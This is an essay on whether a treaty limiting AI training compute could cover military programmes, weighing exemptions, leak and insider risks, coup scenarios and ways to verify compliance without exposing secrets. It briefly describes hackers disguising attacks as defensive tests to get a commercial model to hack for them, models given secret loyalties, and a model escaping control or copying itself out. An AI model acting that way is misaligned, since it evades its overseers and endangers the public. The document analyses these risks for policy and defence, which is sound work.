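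A state's hackers would be much harder to keep out. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters. They concluded that companies could not yet withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and would probably need help from the national security community to do so. The June memorandum offers some of that help by directing defence and intelligence agencies to work with willing companies on vetting staff, protecting data centres and stopping attempts to copy a model's abilities through distillation. An exempt programme might therefore be harder to steal from than a company, but it would also be a more attractive target. If a contractor did the training, thieves could try the contractor first.

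The illustrative model assumed a 5% chance that the military's AI model leaks to everyone, and a limit on misuse then kept 94% of its effect. If that chance were about 26%, the limit would keep only 73%, the same as a limit on loss of control keeps when failures are independent. If some failures are shared and others independent, which is more plausible, the chance of a leak would have to reach about 58% before the limit on misuse did as badly as the limit on loss of control.

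A small annual risk of a leak can add up over time. If a model had a 5% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it had already leaked would pass 26% in the sixth year, and nobody could take back a leaked model.

These thresholds rest on the assumption that a leak makes misuse easier but does not affect loss of control, which is too generous to the limit on loss of control. A thief might run the model without the army's precautions, or train it further. If a leak also restored the whole risk of losing control, a 26% chance of a leak would leave a limit on loss of control with about 54% of its effect and a limit on misuse with 73%. A leak would probably restore only part of that risk, because running a stolen model is less demanding, and perhaps less dangerous, than training a new one.

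A military programme can also cause harm without a leak. Letters containing anthrax spores, posted to American news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist responsible for the flask, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

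If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted insider whose job was to protect people against anthrax. Such a person might gain more from a capable model than a member of the public, since he already has the equipment and the germs. Suppose each of the 5,000 cleared users in the illustrative model is ten times as likely as an ordinary person to cause a disaster. With the original 5% leak chance, the total risk would rise from 3.6% to 7.8% a year. A limit on misuse would still keep about 88% of its effect, because 5,000 people is a small number compared with a million.

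### Can a limit on misuse exempt the misusers?

The American and British governments concluded that the hackers behind WannaCry worked for North Korea and that those behind NotPetya worked for Russian military intelligence. The NSA's leak gave these states tools they used in the attacks, and a military exemption would let them train better tools of their own.

States have already tried using commercial models for cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The model did most of the hacking, but the hackers first had to disguise the attacks as defensive tests, which they would not have needed to do with a military model of their own.

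Biological and chemical weapons raise the same difficulty, as the Soviet and Syrian programmes showed. The US State Department assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes today, which Russia denies. A state may need an AI model's advice less than the small violent sect in the earlier example does, but it has the laboratories and trained staff to act on it. Fear of retaliation restrains governments more than it restrains the sect, though it did not stop the Soviet programme.

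An exemption would also leave surveillance untouched, but this is a weaker reason for a training limit because agencies can do a great deal of surveillance with existing models. The June memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, calls its assurances on civil liberties "lip service". Outsiders have some reason to doubt such assurances, since a federal appeals court held in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which had gone on in secret for years.

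An exemption would therefore do little to weaken a limit's protection against misuse by terrorists and criminals, who would still lose access to the best new models. But it would leave the risk of deliberate misuse by the exempt states as high as it was before the treaty.

If negotiators wanted one limit to cover both kinds of misuse, how it compared with a limit on independent losses of control would depend on how dangerous they thought the exempt states were. If those states together had a 15% chance a year of deliberately causing a disaster with their AI models, the total risk of misuse in the illustrative model would be about 69% without a limit and 18% with one that exempted them. The limit would then keep roughly the same share of its effect as the limit on losses of control. If the chance were lower than 15%, the limit on misuse would keep a larger share of its effect.

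People inside an exempt state might also turn its models against their own country. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI that surpassed the best human experts at planning, weapons development or hacking could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. A plotter might make AI systems loyal to one person, give them secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or deny everyone else access to the most useful abilities.

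A military exemption would bring about the last of these conditions by law, since only the exempt programme could train the most capable new models. It might also make the first more likely. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet coup wanted a KGB special unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. A model trained to refuse as little as possible would be more likely than soldiers or officials to carry out such orders, at least if it was under control.

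The difference might not hold. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that people who attempted such a coup would make it easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take over. They would have to trust the systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep the systems in check. In that case, misusing the exempt programme's models could cause the loss of control.

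## Could a limit cover military programmes without exposing their secrets?

A limit could probably cover military programmes without exposing their most important secrets, but the tools for checking compliance are not ready. Inspectors would need to learn only whether a data centre had carried out a training run above the limit. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Until then, a treaty would need a compromise, and the least damaging options would let armed forces run existing models and adapt them slightly.

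### What the proposals would ask of an army

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains no military exemption, so its limit of 10^24 FLOP applies to armed forces as well as companies. Article IV sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. That limit is about 0.02% of the computation used to train Grok 4. An intelligence agency could adapt an old commercial model to its work but could do little to make it more capable.

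Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the state would have to send its training code to an international technical body and give the body's staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and the body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished version. To protect secrets, inspectors may not carry data out of the building, and the body must guard against unauthorised disclosure. But Article X requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. An American agency that used 5 × 10^22 FLOP to post-train a model on intercepted messages might therefore have to give that model to a body that shares its information with Beijing, which the agency would be very unlikely to accept.

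The agency would have more freedom below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires no report or approval. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens, or more than a million 1,000-word reports.

States would also have to declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and accept continuous monitoring of it. The rule would cover military computers that have nothing to do with AI, such as a supercomputer that simulates nuclear warheads. If the technical body could not tell what a cluster's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Article VII(5) softens the rule for sensitive sites by allowing more automated measurement and less physical access for foreign inspectors. A bank in São Paulo with 20 chips might therefore have inspectors on site while the Pentagon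 had only sensors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that other parties may find unequal checks unfair, and that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all.

The United States and China would start as the only members of the agreement's Executive Council, which takes decisions by consensus. Any party could request a challenge inspection, and if both governments approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Either government could therefore block inspections of its own bases. Article IV(4) lets the technical body authorise larger training runs for activities that its director considers safe, unless either government objects. The article's examples are all civilian, but it does not rule out military runs, so the two governments could in principle allow them for each other.

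*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the council 15 members, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. A majority could order a challenge inspection, and exceptions to the limit needed a two-thirds vote, so no great power could have shielded its bases on its own. Washington and Beijing would find the later version easier to sign, but they could also bend its rules more easily.

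An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), covers military programmes more explicitly but has weaker verification. It bans "civilian or military" development above 10^24 FLOP, with no exceptions. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate later on access for independent investigators. Until those talks succeeded, the ban on military training would depend on trust, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

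Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare might require a ministry to admit inspectors to its sites. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. The one without on-site inspectors, proposed by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in 2025, relies on cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, restricted links between chips, and kill-switches that disable chips. An intelligence agency might prefer this approach because no foreigner would enter its data centre, but a general might worry that a kill-switch could fail or be used by an enemy during a war.

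Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out sovereignty, so their results show what could work if a ministry agreed. They find that monitoring known sites stays feasible even under a low limit, because in the worst case someone can cut the power. Hidden chips get much harder to find as the limit falls. They cite work by Epoch AI that located the sites of only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no publicly known owner. Negotiators therefore have a reason to make checks on declared military sites tolerable, since a ministry that objects to the checks would have one more reason not to declare a site.

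### One exempt laboratory for the world

Two papers from October 2023 propose a limit that would apply to every national military but exempt one international laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone may train models using more than a set amount of computation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) *Taking control* (2023) adds that MAGIC should work to national-security standards, with clearances, strict access rules and an isolated network. MAGIC's researchers would study how to control very capable models without having to race anyone.

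The case against letting only MAGIC exceed the limit is that an international laboratory knows no better than an army how to control AI far more capable than today's. If the limit is low enough to exceed safely, states will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure that exceeding it is safe, it is unsafe for MAGIC to exceed it too. The exemption also makes the limit harder to defend politically, because a government can more easily persuade its generals that a limit is too dangerous for anyone to exceed than that somebody else should exceed it.

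A defender of MAGIC could reply that a laboratory without rivals can stop when a result looks alarming, and that some safety research may need more capable models than the limit allows. In the illustrative model used earlier, a limit that exempted two military programmes kept 42% of its effect on loss of control when failures were partly shared. With one exempt laboratory, it would keep about 50%. Even if extra care cut the laboratory's own chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%, the figure would rise only to 55%, because the shared flaw would remain. MAGIC would do much better only if its researchers found the flaw before they trained a model capable enough for it to matter.

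### How can a check answer only one question?

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. To verify a training limit, inspectors need to know whether a site has carried out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, but not what the model is for, whose messages it was trained on or what it produces for its users. During a visit, managed access lets the host hide everything that doesn't bear on the agreed question, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

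A yes-or-no answer carries very little information. A year of weekly answers would give inspectors 52 bits, too few to store a seven-letter word in ordinary computer text. The difficult part is giving inspectors reason to believe the answer without showing them the evidence behind it.

Under **perimeter monitoring**, inspectors count a site's chips, check how they are connected, and seal the racks. Cameras and other sensors can then show whether anyone has opened a rack, without revealing what the chips are calculating. Inspectors need to be present often at first, and then mainly for repairs and random visits. For a small site, the count alone may be enough, since 100 H100s would need almost ten months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

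However, counting the chips also reveals whatever else is in the room. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI chips away from sensitive equipment such as advanced weapons, which a defence ministry could start doing now without a treaty. For sites whose location is itself secret, they suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them somewhere undisclosed. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could still trust a container after it was moved.

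A perimeter can also cover data. Inspectors might confirm that a site has no outside connection, or monitor the connections it has. Many military networks are already isolated, which makes this easier. But Harack and colleagues note that it is unclear how outsiders could reliably check the computing inside an isolated site, because most methods of checking remotely need some connection.

**Power and network measurements** show how busy the chips are. If a ministry declares that it uses its chips to answer questions for six hours a day, but the meter shows them running at full load all night, inspectors can ask why. Hourly totals reveal little, but very detailed readings can leak the data on the chips, so a ministry would have good reason to refuse them. Meters are ordinary technology, but even detailed readings cannot yet reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing, so power data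 is better for detecting that a ministry has left something out of its declaration than for identifying what it left out.

**Slow links between chips** would make large training runs impractical, which goes further than detecting a violation. In training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different examples, and they must keep exchanging corrections so that the copies stay the same. One exchange for a model with 100 billion parameters involves about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per correction. That takes about 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second, so in a run with 100,000 exchanges, communication alone would take five years. But in inference, each group can answer questions without the others, and a 1,000-word answer crosses the same link in less than a thousandth of a second.

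The chips within a group still need fast links, so each group must be too small to break the limit on its own in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, or two years at the faster rate that Scher and colleagues assume. Their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory could hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. An army could run a very large model on such hardware, and inspectors could confirm that the hardware is poorly suited to training one by looking at cables and switches, without seeing any data.

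*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists such limits among the methods that are particularly promising or neglected. But they rely on training needing more communication than inference, and that gap depends on today's methods. Researchers are looking for ways to train with less communication, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to spread large runs over distant sites with little loss. Scher and colleagues would ban research into such methods. If a treaty exempted military research from that ban, military scientists could make the slow links useless as a limit on training.

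**Re-running declared work** is the most thorough check on what the chips have done. The ministry declares each job and keeps the program, the data and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors choose segments at random, and trusted computers repeat them to check that the results approximately match those declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a small cluster that both sides secure for this purpose. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, which prevents the ministry from faking the result. They can take away only a "pass" or "fail", because the ministry controls what leaves the building.

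A lower limit is safer if it works, but it is harder to police at a large site because inspectors must repeat more segments of the declared work. Suppose a military site has 10,000 H100s and declares a year of harmless work, but spent part of that year on a prohibited run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 8% of the year. If inspectors repeat 50 random segments of equal size, and every false one fails the test, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.92^50, or about 98%. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 0.8% of the year, and the same 50 checks would catch it about 33% of the time. Inspectors would need about 300 checks to raise that to 91%.

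Inspectors also have to know that the ministry's chips used the same data that it brings to the trusted cluster, a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked. A cryptographic commitment can establish this. It is a short string of characters, calculated from a file, that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would no longer match if anybody changed them. Monitoring devices at the ministry's site would send inspectors these strings as the work happened. Months later, the ministry could bring the encrypted files to the cluster, where software would compare the strings, run the agreed tests and report the result.

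A delay like this would suit an army, because an operation that is secret in March may matter less by September. But it works badly for a limit meant to prevent loss of control, because if a model escapes during training, inspectors checking six months later can only explain what went wrong. Slow links and chip counts protect better against this danger because they apply before or during the run.

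Harack and colleagues also describe hardware that encrypts a model as soon as training ends, using one key from each side. The developer gets the other side's key only after the model passes its tests. This would stop an army from using a prohibited model, but not from creating one. It would also let a rival delay the army's newest system by disputing a test, which few generals would accept in a crisis.

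### How ready are the methods?

AI companies already have some of the necessary tools. In one demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data that none of them revealed. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a feature of many newer chips that keeps data secret even while the chip processes it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks the approach is ready for commercial models, but warns against trusting it to protect state secrets from a power such as the United States or China that is determined to break it. A successful test with a company is therefore weak evidence that an intelligence agency could safely use the same method.

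Baker and colleagues are also wary of relying on security features inside AI chips. Independent researchers have broken such features in products from several leading companies. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices look more promising for military sites. They can be simple enough for both sides to take apart and examine, and technicians could attach some to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce such devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread.

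The strictest limits would also require detecting smaller training runs than the ones these methods work best on. Baker and colleagues designed theirs to oversee thousands of chips working for several months. At the rate used earlier, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, four times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to verify, but it would allow far more capable models.

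Governments could start sooner with methods that rely on people, such as interviews with engineers, protection for whistleblowers, and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret military programme would choose its staff for loyalty. Scher and colleagues propose that states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treat retaliation against them as a breach of the agreement. A government would then have to let an engineer report a classified training run to an international body without prosecuting them, which many defence ministries would find harder to accept than a camera.

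Some doubts will remain until people try to defeat the whole verification system. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for exercises in which teams do so, and for work on how to respond when inspectors find a violation. Most of the evidence so far consists of designs and expert judgement. It supports the view that no known obstacle makes secret-preserving checks impossible, but it is not yet strong enough to justify relying on them to ensure that a rival's military complies.

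### Comparing the compromises

The table compares six possible arrangements for military programmes. In all six, the limit binds companies. The percentages come from the illustrative model. "Outsiders" means terrorists, criminals and others without lawful access to a military model.

| Compromise | What remains of a limit on loss of control | What remains of a limit on misuse | Why a defence ministry might refuse |
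|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | About 42% to 73%, and less if armies race | Most protection against outsiders; almost none against exempt states | It fears rivals' programmes more than it values its own |
| Inference only | Nearly all | Nearly all against outsiders; states can still misuse existing models | It cannot train a model on secret data, and its models grow old |
| Limited post-training | Most, while small runs add little ability | Most against outsiders; an army could remove a model's safeguards | It cannot build a new model from scratch |
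| Computing quota | Most at first, then less unless the quota shrinks | Most against outsiders; states get better models than anyone else | It must declare a site and accept regular cuts |
| Mutual inspection by rivals | Nearly all, if the checks work | Nearly all, including against states' new models | Rivals come close to its secrets, using unproven methods |
| Joint laboratory | About 50% | Most, unless a model leaks or a member takes a copy | It gives up its own programme and shares the results |

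A full exemption for military programmes is the easiest option to negotiate, but the worst for a limit meant to prevent loss of control of AI. Perimeter monitoring could still reduce the risk, for instance by confirming that an exempt site has no outside connection through which a model might copy itself. A ministry might agree to this because the same isolation helps it keep its secrets.

Under an inference-only rule, an analyst could still give a model classified documents along with a question, and the model could use them in its answer without any change to its parameters. This would also suit agencies that show each secret only to staff who need it, because the model wouldn't retain the documents after the session unless somebody stored them. But a model can process only a limited amount of material at once, and some skills, such as interpreting an unusual kind of radar signal, may need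 training. Military leaders' main objection would probably be that a rival might be training a better model.

Limited post-training would meet more of the known demand, because in March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to train existing commercial models on classified data. The draft by Scher and colleagues already permits post-training up to 10^23 FLOP. The compromise would let a ministry prove the size of such a run without showing anyone the data or handing over the model. That much compute is enough to post-train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens, or some 12 million reports of 1,000 words. A treaty would have to count successive runs on the same model together, so that a ministry couldn't exceed the limit through a series of smaller runs.

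This allowance is safe only while a small amount of post-training adds little ability. Scher and colleagues worry about future methods that get much more out of it, and such a method might arrive with little warning. Negotiators could respond by lowering the allowance if the treaty let someone do so quickly. In the draft, the technical body's director can change a limit at once for security reasons, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The American or Chinese government could therefore restore its own army's allowance by withholding approval.

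Negotiators can estimate how far ahead of companies a computing quota would put an army. If training methods keep improving at their current pace, an army with a quota ten times the civilian limit could now train models that companies could not lawfully match for about two years. That lead might satisfy a ministry that wants to stay ahead of criminals and smaller states, but it would not satisfy one that wants to stay ahead of a rival with the same quota.

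Mutual inspection offers the most protection if it works, and imperfect checks could make restraint worthwhile years before perfect ones exist. In the two-state game described earlier, state A was 40% confident that B's military was refraining, and needed to be more than 50% confident before it would refrain too. Suppose inspectors have a method that detects a secret programme only half the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, A's confidence rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%. With these invented numbers, any detection rate above one in three would be enough. A leader who saw less danger in AI, or who started with less trust, would need a more reliable method.

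Limited post-training, with checks only on its size, is probably the best of the six to start with. It removes the main practical reason for an exemption and gives up little protection against loss of control, at least at first. It could also lead to mutual inspection, because the same meters, seals and slow links would already be in place when better methods arrived. The United States and China could start with unclassified sites, where a mistake would expose less. A joint laboratory would require much more trust between them and, in the illustrative model, would leave more risk.

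The research needs funding first. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, in an open letter of 28 July 2026 quoted by tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Harack and colleagues want governments and companies to test verification methods in the open and to pay outsiders who find flaws. A defence ministry could volunteer one of its own unclassified data centres for testing. It would then know what a rival's inspectors could learn before it had to admit any.
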